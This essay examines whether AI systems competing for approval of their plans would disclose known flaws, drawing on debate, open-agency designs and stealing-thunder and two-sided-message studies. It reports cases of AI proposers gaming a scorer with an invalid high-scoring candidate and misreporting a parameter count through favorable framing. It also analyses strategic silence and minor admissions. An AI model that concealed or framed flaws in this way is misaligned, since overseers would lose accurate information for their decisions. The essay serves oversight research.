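# Disclosing one's own weaknesses before a rival exposes them

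## AI systems that propose plans, and their rivals

People who reveal a damaging fact about themselves usually suffer less from it than if an opponent reveals it first. Trial lawyers call this tactic stealing thunder, and psychologists have studied it in experiments. Related research examines two-sided messages, persuasive messages that mention arguments against their own position, such as an advertisement that admits the product is expensive. In both cases, the speaker accepts some harm from mentioning the weakness and hopes to gain something in return, usually credibility or the chance to describe the problem first.

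Designers of AI systems now face a version of the same problem. Programmers and scientists run several AI systems on one task and choose among the results, and some researchers want people to make much larger decisions this way. Each system does better if its plan wins, but it may have information that counts against the plan and that a rival may be about to reveal.

### The open agency model

Eric Drexler's 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model* contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. In the older one, a single powerful agent has its own goals, makes plans that may in effect be secret, and carries them out. Drexler's alternative splits this work among many systems. People write the goals as prompts for a varied set of generative models, such as large language models, which can produce many different outputs from one instruction. The models propose a range of plans, most of which are discarded.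 Other systems, independent of the models that wrote the plans, compare and criticize the proposals. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and schedule, while monitoring systems report results so that the plan can change.

In 2023 Drexler wrote of "human guidance" without specifying who picks the winning plan. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he described choosing the plan as "a task for humans advised by AI systems that compete to identify problems". He kept that division of labor in a later summary of his work, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, and compared it to how large organizations already run ambitious projects.

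The design is attractive because no single part has to be trustworthy. A planning model may be inclined to mislead, but critics with different training and objectives review its plan before the decision, and any one of them could expose the deception. Drexler adds that the design describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so a single very capable model could in principle write the plan in one role and attack it in another. This conflicts a little with the reliance on diverse critics, since two copies of one model are likely to miss the same things.

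Parts of the arrangement already exist. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which one agent generates research hypotheses, another criticizes them, and a third ranks them in a tournament with Elo ratings, the scoring method used in chess. A scientist sets the research goal and can step in with ideas or feedback. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than early ones. Because the ratings came from the system's own tournament, the rise mainly shows that hypotheses got better at winning it. There is stronger evidence of their quality from outside experts, who also preferred the system's output on 11 open biomedical problems, and from laboratory tests, in which some hypotheses held up. Software teams use a more casual version of the practice. A practitioner's post, *Parallel Coding Agents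 Are Changing the Developer Workflow*, describes teams that run up to 15 agents on a project and merge the options they prefer.

A proposer is a person or AI system that puts forward a plan and gains if it is approved. A rival gains if that plan is rejected, either because it has a plan of its own or because its job is to criticize. The judge is the person or AI model that decides whether to approve the plan.

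Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new computer system. An AI proposer offers to do the whole move in one weekend. It knows that nobody has ever tested restoring the records from backup, so if the move goes wrong on Sunday night the hospital may have no way to get them back. A rival offers a slower plan that moves one department at a time over several months. The hospital's head of IT is the judge and will approve one of the two. (For an AI system, "knows" need mean no more than that the information was in what it read or produced while preparing the plan, for instance in a maintenance log.)

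### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) gave an earlier and more formal version of the idea that a rival will find what a judge would miss. In *AI safety via debate*, they proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, so one agent's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport, but can easily weigh the point once an agent raises it.

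The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope both agents will settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge limited to quick calculations can check a proposed answer to any problem in a class called NP. By listening to two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be much larger.

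Open agencies and debate both have an adversary challenge an AI system's claims before a human decides. Debate is mainly a training method, and a trained agent can answer without an opponent, whereas in an open agency the contest takes place over each real decision. Debaters are normally copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. This matters because, as Irving and colleagues warn, a much stronger agent might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. The varied proposers and critics in Drexler's open agencies are not guaranteed to be equally strong.

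In debate, showing that one of the opponent's arguments is misleading is enough to win, even if the others stand, but a plan with a flaw may still be the best one available. This is the difference that matters most for disclosure. The weekend move could be the right choice for the hospital even after the head of IT learns about the backups, if the old system is failing and a slow move would be more dangerous. Irving and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which arguments combine several pieces of weak evidence. They suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when the debater has overstated it. A debater who is open about a weakness therefore leaves the opponent with less to attack.

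### Why a proposer would hide a flaw

When an AI system is rewarded for getting a judge to approve its plan, a flaw the judge doesn't know about doesn't reduce the reward. Neither do bad consequences that appear after the reward is given. Training strengthens whatever behavior came before a reward, so if plans that omit their flaws win approval more often, the system will tend to omit them, even if nobody designed it to deceive. Researchers call the general phenomenon reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well with a flawed judge without doing the task better.

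*Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper on an AI research agent that improves itself, gives an example with an automatic judge. The task was to find a quantum code on seven qubits, and larger codes earned higher scores. Because the checking program gave partial credit for near misses, an invalid candidate of size 25 scored 0.8127, slightly above the 0.80 for a confirmed code of size 24. One proposer submitted that invalid candidate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, raises the same concern about contests such as Co-Scientist's, where AI reviewers decide which hypotheses win. The survey warns that this design may produce winners that are "persuasive to the judge rather than true", but it does not measure how often that happens.

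Competition for approval does not always reward pandering. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study a game where a judge must pick one of two speakers, such as two chatbots that have answered the same question. One speaker knows the answer, the other knows nothing, and each cares only about being picked. The judge has a rough idea of the truth and can rule out some answers. If she picks at random whenever both answers look possible, the speakers drift toward safe, middling answers that fit what she already expects. If she instead favors the more extreme answer in those cases, the safe answer loses its advantage, and the informed speaker does best by telling the truth. Hörner and Onuchic show that the judge could do no better than this honest outcome, even if she could commit to her rules in advance.

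That is encouraging, but the informed speaker in their game has nothing embarrassing to reveal, because its knowledge is what makes it the better choice. The hospital's proposer knows something that makes its plan look worse, so the pressure to disclose it has to come from somewhere else, and the rival is the obvious candidate.

### Flaws the rival can see and flaws it cannot

A rival that spots a flaw in a plan can point it out to the judge and add that the proposer didn't disclose it. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behavior that the other agent reveals, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. So a proposer that expects exposure risks being penalized both for the flaw and for hiding it.

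All of this depends on the rival being able to see the flaw. If the weekend timetable sets aside no hours for switching back to the old system, the rival can point that out and the head of IT can check. The untested backup is harder to catch because it is a fact about the hospital's past that the proposer came across and the plan omits. A sharp rival might notice that the plan never mentions a test restore and ask about it, but it cannot show that no test took place. If the proposer answers vaguely, the judge has only the two systems' claims to go on. Irving and colleagues illustrate this problem with a coin toss. Two agents cannot usefully debate whether the coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it.

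*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a judge who hears two better-informed agents, each able to present only true arguments. The agent that deserves to win usually has more arguments available, and the judge tries to design rules under which it wins. When each agent can see which arguments the other could make, good rules reduce the error very fast as the deserving side's lead in arguments grows. When the agents cannot see this, the error shrinks only in proportion to the lead. With ten times as many arguments on the right side, the simple rule the paper proposes for that case would still pick the wrong side roughly one time in eleven. The parallel is loose, because the private information in this model is the opponent's stock of arguments and not a defect in a plan. Still, the result shows how much accuracy a judge can lose when the contestants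 know little about each other.

A rival with more access can find flaws it would otherwise miss. If the head of IT gives it the maintenance logs, for example, it can find the untested backup. Irving and colleagues go further and suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes as it works. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not always to refute in front of a judge.

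Drexler's readers disagreed about how strong the threat of exposure would be in an open agency. One commenter on the essay objected that selection could push the whole system in a bad direction even if every part were mostly honest, for example if agents competed for larger budgets. Another replied that each deceptive answer leaves a record, and that people who catch a model deceiving them will stop using it. The reply holds only for deceptions that someone eventually catches, and it is in tension with Drexler's own design. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recommends using fixed models on a series of separate problems, each in effect a one-off decision with no memory of the last, because this makes collusion hard. A model used this way has no reputation of its own to protect from one decision to the next. Unless people keep the record for it, any penalty for hiding a flaw has to come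 within the single decision.

### Five responses to a known flaw

A proposer that knows of a flaw in its plan can do one of five things. In the hospital case they look like this:

- Fix it: the proposer restores a full copy of the records from backup, confirms that it works, and only then submits the weekend plan.
- Stay silent: the proposer submits the weekend plan and leaves the backups out.
- Disclose candidly, so that the judge can weigh the flaw correctly: "Nobody has ever tested restoring these records from backup, so if the move fails the hospital could lose them."
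- Disclose with favorable framing, which makes the flaw seem smaller than it is: "Nightly backups protect the records throughout, and staff can confirm the restore procedure as part of routine follow-up."
- Make a minor admission, which owns up to a small flaw and passes over the larger one: "Staff may find the new screens unfamiliar for the first few days."

Fixing the flaw is best for the hospital when possible, but it takes time, and some flaws can't be fixed. The speed of the move, for example, can't be fixed because it is part of what the proposer is offering.

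Candid disclosure and favorable framing are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both put the fact in front of the judge. They differ in what the judge ends up believing. *Infinity Machine* also describes a real case of this, from another of its tasks, in which a proposer had to shrink a model that adds numbers, using as few parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as possible. The proposer reported cutting the model from five parameters to one, but it had rewritten the others as fixed constants in the program, and a strict count still gave five. Its final message did mention the constants, under the label "Review risk", and added: "A human reviewer could read that as weights hidden in the architecture." This was more useful than silence, because a careful reviewer could follow it up. But the message presented the problem as a possible reading, when it was what the proposer had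 done, and the headline number stayed at one.

Open agencies and debate both rest on the hope that a competent rival gives a proposer reason to fix a flaw or disclose it candidly. But favorable framing or a minor admission may work just as well with the judge and require less of the proposer, in which case competition would produce proposals that sound frank but mislead. If the rival cannot see a flaw, the proposer may do best to say nothing about it. The question is which of these five responses a proposer would learn if its reward depended on approval and a rival could object, and whether the answer depends on what the rival can see and how the judge treats an admitted flaw. In the hospital's case, the head of IT might read that nobody has ever tested the restore, or only that staff can confirm it as part of routine follow-up.

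## Why revealing a weakness first reduces its damage

Trial lawyers debated how juries treat an admitted flaw long before psychologists tested it. Most handbooks tell lawyers to bring up the bad fact themselves. In one, Mauet and McCrimmon warned, "If you don't divulge the information, your opponent will, with twice the impact." Nguyen and colleagues (2021) quote that line in *Stealing thunder*, their study of how much detail a confession needs.

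A minority of lawyers think disclosing a weakness first is a mistake. Robert Klonoff and Paul Colby's sponsorship theory holds that jurors expect each lawyer to present the best possible case, so when a lawyer brings up a bad fact about her own client, they conclude that it must be too important to leave out. *Playing with Fire* (Stanchi 2008) compares both camps' claims with the experimental evidence and gives the example of a woman suing for employment discrimination whose previous employer had fired her. Under sponsorship theory, her lawyer should not mention the firing, even if the other side probably will, and should tell the jury in closing that it is irrelevant.

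### The first experiments

Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested the tactic in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* by having students judge trials as jurors. They wrote three versions of each trial. In the "no thunder" version, the damaging fact never came up. In the "thunder" version, opposing counsel, as the rival, revealed it. In the "stolen thunder" version, the side that the fact hurt revealed it first.

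Williams and colleagues recruited 257 participants for the criminal trial from introductory psychology classes at two large universities in the American Midwest. The participants read or heard the trial of a man accused of assault who had previous convictions for the same crime. In the thunder version, the prosecutor brought out the convictions at the end of the man's testimony. In the stolen thunder version, his own attorney raised them first and argued that they had no bearing on his guilt, and the prosecutor then repeated them. Jurors were most inclined to believe he was guilty when the prosecutor revealed the convictions, less inclined when his own attorney did, and least inclined when they never heard of them.

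Stanchi notes that in the stolen thunder version, the judge also told the jurors that past convictions were irrelevant to guilt, so some of the benefit may have come from that instruction rather than the attorney's admission.

The civil trial, with 148 students, does not have this problem. A shipyard worker had died of lung cancer, and his family blamed his exposure to asbestos. Their main expert had used medical records to conclude that asbestos caused the cancer, but in an earlier trial he had testified that this method was not scientifically valid. In the thunder version, the defense confronted him with the earlier testimony. In the stolen thunder version, he brought it up himself. In both versions he gave the same rather weak answer, that an expert could testify for either side of a controversial issue.

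Among jurors who heard about the expert's earlier testimony from the defense, 43% found for the family, compared with 65% of those who heard about it from the expert himself and 58% of those who never heard about it. If the three groups were about the same size, each had around 50 students, so the 22-point gap between the first two groups is about 11 people. The 7-point gap between the last two is three or four people and could easily be chance. Jurors' opinions on whether asbestos had caused the cancer barely differed between versions, which is odd because that was the question the expert was there to address.

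Because the expert gave the same reply in both versions, the difference between 43% and 65% must come from who raised the fact and when. Few other courtroom studies isolate this. Douglas Rice and Ellen Leggett, for example, showed mock jurors videotaped opening statements in a suit over a car that had overturned and killed its driver. In one version, the family's lawyer said in advance that the young man had been drinking and that his blood alcohol was within the legal limit. In the comparison version, the lawyer never mentioned the drinking. Jurors who heard the disclosure gave less weight to the defense's argument about alcohol, and they rated the family's lawyer as more honest and the defense lawyer as less honest and more nervous. But as Klonoff and Colby objected, a comparison of this kind only shows that answering an attack early is better than never answering it.

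### Greater credibility

Williams and colleagues favored the explanation that a person who volunteers a damaging fact seems honest. People expect others to hide what hurts them, so when someone doesn't, the audience trusts that person more and gives more weight to the rest of what they say. In *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, a master's thesis that reviews the early research, Kotowski (2004) traces the idea to a 1978 experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken. Participants learned about a speaker's background and audience, then read a speech. They found the speaker more sincere and more persuasive when the speech went against what they would expect from both. Kotowski also retells the psychologist Robert Cialdini's story about a waiter who earned unusually large tips. If a customer ordered a dish that was not good that evening, the waiter admitted it and suggested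 something slightly cheaper. Customers concluded that he was on their side and took his advice for the rest of the meal.

Williams and colleagues supported this explanation with a path analysis, a statistical method that checks whether data fit a proposed chain of causes. Their data fit a chain in which who reveals the fact affects how credible the revealing side looks, and credibility affects the verdict. In the civil trial, jurors found the expert as credible when he revealed the damaging fact himself as when it never came up, and less credible when the defense revealed it. In the criminal trial, though, stealing thunder raised the defendant's credibility only marginally. The analysis also can't establish that credibility affected the verdict, because the experimenters randomly assigned the version each juror heard but did not control how credible each juror found the witness. Jurors who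 had already decided in favor of the family might have rated its expert more generously, which would produce the same pattern.

Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found results that credibility does not explain well. Their mock jurors read the transcript of a vehicular homicide trial. The defendant had collided head-on with another car, whose driver died, and he blamed the death on slow emergency workers. The damaging fact was that he had been drinking at a party beforehand. In one stolen thunder version, he admitted this and added that he had believed himself fit to drive, and in another he only admitted it.

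The plain admission led to significantly fewer guilty verdicts than exposure by the prosecutor. The admission with the excuse also led to fewer, but the difference was not significant. But only this version made the defendant look more credible. Dolnik and colleagues acknowledged that the excuse was weak and that jurors might have found it self-serving, and a better one might have done more.

Dolnik and colleagues also checked whether the advantage of stealing thunder shrank once they adjusted for how credible jurors found the defendant. It should have shrunk if credibility explained the effect, but it did not do so significantly. Kotowski thinks this test was too crude to settle the matter. The 1993 study measured credibility with only three questions, about how trustworthy, prepared and convincing the speaker was, and the 2003 study did not clearly explain how it combined its questions,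 so the two may have measured different things. Kotowski tried to resolve this, without success, by giving 180 students short stories set in a courtroom and in everyday relationships. He varied whether the person who confessed a bad fact also rebutted it, and whether readers knew that somebody else might reveal it. He expected both to affect credibility, but in the courtroom story neither did.

Credibility has held up better as an explanation in research on companies. *Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) reports three experiments in which either a company or a third party announced the same bad news. People judged the company more favorably and were more willing to choose its products when it made the announcement itself, and its apparent trustworthiness accounted for the difference. Trust probably matters more here than in a trial because a shopper has to decide whether to rely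 on the company in future, while a juror has to decide what happened in the past.

### A changed meaning

Another explanation, from Dolnik and colleagues, is that an admission changes what the evidence seems to mean. Jurors assume, as sponsorship theory does, that lawyers present facts that help their side. When a lawyer offers a harmful fact, jurors have to make sense of the mismatch. Klonoff and Colby predict that jurors will decide the fact must be important, while Dolnik and colleagues predicted that they would decide it could not be as harmful as it looked.

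In their second experiment, jurors who heard the bad news from the defendant rated it as weaker evidence and less damaging to his case than jurors who heard it from the prosecutor. This was true whether the evidence was that he had been drinking, had been speeding or had veered across the road. Kipling Williams, who worked on both the 1993 and 2003 studies, said in Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005) that jurors think the news "must not be so bad if the attorney is willing to bring it up," and that the attorney and client also look honest.

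This evidence for the changed meaning explanation is more direct than any evidence for the credibility explanation in the driving case, but the experiment cannot show when the jurors changed their view of the trial evidence. They may have reinterpreted it and then reached a milder verdict, or they may have reached the verdict for some other reason and then described the evidence in a way that justified it.

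### Old news

The simplest explanation, that people care less about something they have already heard, does not seem to be why the tactic works, at least in the trial Dolnik and colleagues used. If it were, a defendant's admission of drinking should help only when the prosecutor repeats it. But the admission reduced guilty verdicts by about as much when the prosecutor never mentioned the drinking.

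Nguyen and colleagues describe a related idea that survives this test. Commodity theory holds that people value information more when it is hard to get, so a secret that someone else uncovers seems more important than the same fact offered freely. This effect doesn't depend on whether anyone repeats the fact afterward. The best evidence for it comes from journalists, who care about scoops. *The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation* (Struthers and McMinn, 2012) describes a 1998 study in which Ondrus asked working journalists about a political candidate who owed $300,000 in child support. They found the story less interesting when the candidate had revealed the debt himself. But when Ondrus had people write the story, those who had heard of a confession wrote longer articles. She suggested that a politician volunteering such information is itself news.

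### Shallow attention, suspicion and reputation

Stealing thunder works best on people who are not thinking hard. In *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, Howard, Brewer and Williams (2006) played mock jurors a recording of a criminal trial in which the damaging fact was the defendant's record. To distract some jurors, they used a quiet, fast recording full of complicated language, had the jurors rate its sound quality as they listened, and told them they were only helping to calibrate the materials. The other jurors heard a clear recording and were told that their answers mattered. Stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts only among the distracted jurors, who seemed to use the defendant's apparent honesty as a shortcut for judging his case. Stanchi notes that among the attentive jurors, guilty verdicts were more common when thunder was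 stolen. Howard and colleagues suggest that attentive jurors may notice an attempt to influence them and either resent it or overcorrect for it.

Suspicion can also remove the benefit of disclosing first. In one version of Dolnik and colleagues' second driving experiment, the prosecutor accused the defendant of trying to manipulate the jury by revealing the damaging information first. These jurors convicted about as often as those who had heard about the drinking from the prosecutor. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) reports the same pattern for organizations that announce their own crises. The announcement helped only when participants were not explicitly aware that the organization was trying to persuade them. People who were already attached to the brand also responded more warmly to the admission.

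A 2018 study by Krylova and colleagues, cited in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024), matters more than any of these for a proposer facing a rival. People found a confession more credible when the wrongdoing was unlikely to come out otherwise, which makes sense because it takes less honesty to admit what everyone is about to learn. The threat of exposure therefore gives a proposer a reason to confess but also reduces the credit it gets for confessing. The hospital's proposer would earn more trust by admitting that the backup is untested, which its rival probably cannot see, than by admitting that the timetable leaves no hours for switching back.

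The benefit also depends on reputation. In Fennis and Stroebe's experiments, companies benefited from breaking bad news themselves, rather than having others break it, only if they already had a poor reputation. One reading is that the public expects a good company to be open and learns nothing new when it is. For an AI proposer, this would mean that admissions earn the most trust when the system is new or distrusted, and less as judges come to expect them.

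The evidence on how culture affects this tactic is thin. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared organizations' communication, message framing and the public's expressed emotions in six pairs of real crises from Western and non-Western settings. They concluded that the tactic may not work the same way, or as strongly, everywhere. Because the cases differ in many other respects, six pairs are too few to show which cultures respond differently or why.

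### How much to confess

A proposer who admits a weakness only vaguely may gain little by disclosing it first. George W. Bush admitted to past problems with drinking without mentioning his arrest for drunk driving, and Bill Clinton admitted to causing pain in his marriage without naming any affair. Nguyen and colleagues, who use both examples, ran four studies comparing general, moderately specific and highly specific confessions, for mild and for serious wrongdoing, with exposure by a third party. Only the highly specific confessions worked well. General and moderately specific ones gave weak protection to the person's reputation for honesty, and the researchers found no evidence that they improved people's overall opinion of the person.

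That helps a judge, because it suggests that hinting at a flaw earns little credit. A proposer that wrote "some aspects of recovery would benefit from further checks" would get less credit than one that wrote "nobody has ever tested restoring the backups."

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found a kind of detail that helps the person disclosing even though it tells the audience nothing more about the wrongdoing. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about Brian Wallace, a fictional politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. In every version he had returned the money. Some readers learned of the donation from an oversight committee, and the rest learned of it from Wallace. In some of his statements he also explained why he was coming forward, saying that he did not want to break the public's trust and that dishonesty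 was unjust. In others he said his team had found the problem through an extensive investigation. Readers then rated him from 1 to 9.

| Who revealed the donation | Trustworthiness | Expertise | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight committee | 3.76 | 4.66 | 4.34 |
| Wallace | 4.75 | 5.40 | 4.90 |
| Wallace, explaining why he confessed | 5.63 | 6.24 | 5.75 |
| Wallace, explaining how his team found the problem | 5.73 | 6.08 | 5.66 |
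| Wallace, explaining both | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.69 |

Explaining the confession added almost as much to Wallace's trustworthiness as confessing had. Even so, his highest rating was only a little above the middle of the scale, so these messages limited the damage but did not make him admired. Giving both explanations worked no better than giving one, which suggests that readers were not simply impressed by longer statements.

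The researchers then pooled this experiment with five others, for a total of 1,573 participants. Some of the experiments were about a doctor whose patient had suffered from a lack of proper care after surgery. Confessing raised trustworthiness compared with exposure, but the effect was small (a correlation of .13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Explaining why or how still added to trustworthiness but added only slightly to credibility, and the gain in expertise from the main experiment disappeared. The pooled figures deserve more confidence than the table because they include experiments that had not shown clear benefits on their own.

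Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues present these explanations as useful to people who cannot or do not want to say more about what they did. That is a reason for judges to be wary of them. The proposer could write that it had reviewed its plan thoroughly and was raising the backup issue because the hospital deserved full transparency. The head of IT might then trust the proposer more without learning anything else about the backups.

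### What the mock-jury studies leave out

The effect is less reliable than the published successes suggest. In a dating study by Zablocki, reviewed by Kotowski, 70% of the men agreed to a date with a woman who told them she had a sexually transmitted infection, compared with 50% of those who found out some other way. Struthers and McMinn list this study among several unpublished ones without significant results, and say the sample was too small for the difference to mean much. Two others on their list, about a recovering alcoholic in a dating video and a man with HIV, found no clear advantage for confessing. In Struthers and McMinn's own experiment, with 120 undergraduates, the effect of a man revealing his assault conviction depended on whether the rest of his description fitted a racial stereotype. Kathrine Williams (2011), in *The Effects of Prior Knowledge and Stealing Thunder on Interpersonal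 Social Attraction*, had 120 people talk face to face with an actor who sometimes revealed something negative about herself. The results mostly went against Williams's predictions, though she blamed this partly on poor execution and unreliable measures.

Nearly all of these participants were students, often earning course credit. Guchait, Guzzo and colleagues are among the exceptions. In *Should I admit my wrongdoings?*, they recruited hospitality managers to judge employees' mistakes. A student who reads a transcript for half an hour has little at stake, and Howard and colleagues' results suggest this matters. If the tactic works mainly on people who are not paying close attention, a bored student may be much more open to it than a head of IT who will be blamed if the records disappear. But a manager who has to review dozens of AI-written plans in an afternoon may be about as inattentive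 as the distracted jurors.

A deeper limitation is that the experimenter decides at random who confesses. This ensures that the difference in verdicts comes from the confession, but in life people choose whether to confess, and those who do are not a random sample. They may have smaller flaws, expect to be caught, or be more honest. A judge who deals with many proposers might learn what an admission usually signals and adjust, but jurors in a single mock trial can't. The experiments also can't show whether people confess when they have the choice, or which flaws they admit.

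Most of the studies also involve one central damaging fact, so they don't test whether admitting a minor weakness helps a speaker hide a larger one. If disclosure works by building credibility, a proposer that admitted its new screens were unfamiliar might gain trust that made the judge less likely to ask about its backups, much as Cialdini's waiter gained trust by admitting that a dish was bad. If jurors only reinterpret the particular fact they hear about, a small admission should do little to reduce the damage from a larger flaw.

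### When the judge gives a flaw too little weight

In all of the successful experiments, people count the same fact less against someone who discloses it than against someone whose rival reveals it. This helps the person who discloses, but it is a problem for a judge who wants to make the right decision, because a disclosure can inform the judge of a weakness and also lead the judge to give it too little weight.

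The experiments do not show how much weight each fact deserved, so a milder verdict is not always worse. In the assault trial, the judge told jurors that past convictions had no bearing on guilt. By that standard, any juror who counted them erred, and the attorney's admission brought the jury closer to the right answer. People may well overreact to bad news when they hear it from an opponent.

The asbestos trial is more worrying. The expert had once called his own method invalid, which is a good reason to doubt his conclusion, so jurors who knew this should have been less willing to find for the family. But when the expert admitted it himself, 65% of jurors found for the family, compared with 58% of those who had heard nothing about it.

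Discounting an admitted flaw can be reasonable, because someone who volunteers one problem may be less likely to be hiding others and may know that it is minor. But this reasoning assumes that the speaker could have kept the flaw hidden. A defense attorney who knows that the prosecutor has the client's criminal record gives jurors no reason to think either of these things by bringing it up first. Krylova and colleagues' finding suggests that people do consider the chance of discovery, but it doesn't show whether they give it enough weight.

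There is even less reason to discount a weakness because it was disclosed when judging a plan than when judging a defendant. A defendant's honesty may help jurors decide whether to believe his story, but whether the hospital can restore its records does not depend on who mentioned the backups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real chance of losing the records is 4%, and that the head of IT would reject any plan with a risk above 2%. If the rival finds the maintenance log, the head of IT estimates the risk at 4% and turns the plan down. If the proposer reports the same log entry in a frank and helpful tone, the estimate might be only 1%, and the plan goes ahead. The plan would also have gone ahead if nobody had mentioned the entry, but after a disclosure the head of IT has knowingly accepted the risk, at least on paper, and will find it harder to blame the proposer later.

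The obvious remedy is for a rival to tell the head of IT that the proposer mentioned the backups only to look honest before someone else raised them. Dolnik and colleagues tested this accusation in the driving trial, and it removed the whole advantage of confessing. The defendant was still no worse off than if the prosecutor had exposed him, so a proposer that is sure to be exposed would lose nothing by going first. But a rival could make this accusation even when the proposer was sincere, and a judge who always believed it would stop giving any credit for candor.

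Another option is for someone other than the judge to collect the known problems with each plan from both the proposer and the rival, and list them without saying who reported what. The head of IT would then have to judge the untested backup on its own merits, without relying on the proposer's apparent honesty. Either remedy reduces the reward for admitting a flaw, which makes silence more attractive when the rival cannot see the maintenance logs.

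## Admitting a weakness and answering it in the same message

A proposer that mentions the untested backup can leave the matter there, or it can go on to explain why the judge shouldn't worry. Persuasion researchers have studied this choice since the 1940s, mostly outside the courtroom. They distinguish three kinds of message, which in the hospital's case might look like this:

- One-sided, with only arguments in favor: "The weekend move will have every department on the new system by Monday morning, and staff will never have to work with two systems at once."
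- Two-sided and non-refutational, which adds an argument against the plan and leaves it unanswered: "Nobody has ever tested restoring the records from backup."
- Two-sided and refutational, which adds the argument and answers it: "Nobody has ever tested restoring the records from backup, but the nightly backups have run for four years without an error, so a failed restore is very unlikely."

The refutational message gives a bad answer, because backup software can finish every night without an error and still leave copies that nobody can restore. A good answer would be that staff will restore a full copy on Thursday and call off the move if that fails. Persuasion researchers would count both messages as refutational, since each contains an answer. For the head of IT, though, the good answer adds to a candid disclosure, while the bad one turns the disclosure into favorable framing.

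Experiments on stealing thunder mainly compare confessing a damaging fact with having an opponent expose it. Experiments on two-sided messages usually involve no opponent. They compare mentioning a drawback, which may be a fact, a cost or just an opinion, with leaving it out. That comparison matters more to a proposer whose rival probably can't see the flaw.

### What the meta-analyses found

In 1949 Carl Hovland and colleagues reported that one-sided messages about the American war against Japan worked better on people who already agreed with them, while two-sided messages worked better on people who didn't. In *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* (1991), Allen combined the results of many experiments and found that persuasiveness seemed to depend on whether the message answered the opposing arguments, not on the audience's starting opinion. Two-sided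 messages that answered those arguments persuaded more than one-sided messages, which persuaded more than two-sided messages that left them unanswered.

Allen thought this fitted the discounting hypothesis, which holds that people give less weight to a speaker who leaves out the other side. But discounting doesn't explain why admitting a drawback without answering it did worse than hiding it.

Most experiments of this kind use only one or two messages, so a result may come from the wording of a particular text. To address this, Allen and colleagues compared the three types using 17 messages in *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990). They found the same order consistently across the messages.

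In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, published a meta-analysis of 107 studies with 20,111 participants in all, which O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalyzed in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021). On average, two-sided messages were neither more nor less persuasive than one-sided ones (a correlation of −.002). This average combines two opposite effects, which O'Keefe reports separately in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Across 42 studies, two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided ones (a correlation of .08). Across 65 studies, two-sided messages that left the opposing arguments unrefuted were less persuasive than one-sided ones (a correlation of −.05).

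Both effects are small. If about half of all judges would approve a plan, a correlation of .08 means roughly 54 approvals in 100 when the proposer mentions a weakness and answers it, compared with 46 when the proposer doesn't mention it. A correlation of −.05 means roughly 47 or 48 approvals when the proposer mentions the weakness without answering it, compared with 52 or 53 when the proposer doesn't mention it.

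O'Keefe also found that the results depended on whether the message was an advertisement, and that credibility and persuasiveness did not always go together. The table compares two-sided messages with one-sided ones.

| Type of two-sided message | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Refutational, advertising | No significant difference (few studies) | No significant difference (few studies) |
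| Non-refutational, advertising | Higher | No significant difference |
| Refutational, other topics | Higher | Higher |
| Non-refutational, other topics | No significant difference | Lower |

An advertiser who admits a drawback without answering it seems more honest but doesn't persuade more people. One likely reason is that the drawback itself puts some customers off, which offsets the gain in trust. Outside advertising, admitting a drawback without answering it doesn't increase trust either.

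It isn't obvious which rows apply to the hospital. The proposer resembles an advertiser, because it wants the head of IT to choose its product. But the head of IT is reading a technical argument about patient records, which is more like a policy debate. A plain admission would lose the proposer no approvals if the advertising results apply, and a few in every hundred if the others do. Either way, the proposer does at least as well by answering the weakness as by leaving it unanswered.

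A 2006 meta-analysis by Eisend, which covered only advertising, was more favorable to two-sided messages, linking them to higher credibility, better opinions of the brand and a greater intention to buy. O'Keefe and Hoeken left it out of their review because it counted some groups of participants more than once, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Eisend also found that audiences trust a disclosure less when the law requires it, as with health warnings on cigarette advertisements. By the same logic, a proposer would earn less trust for disclosing weaknesses when the instructions require it.

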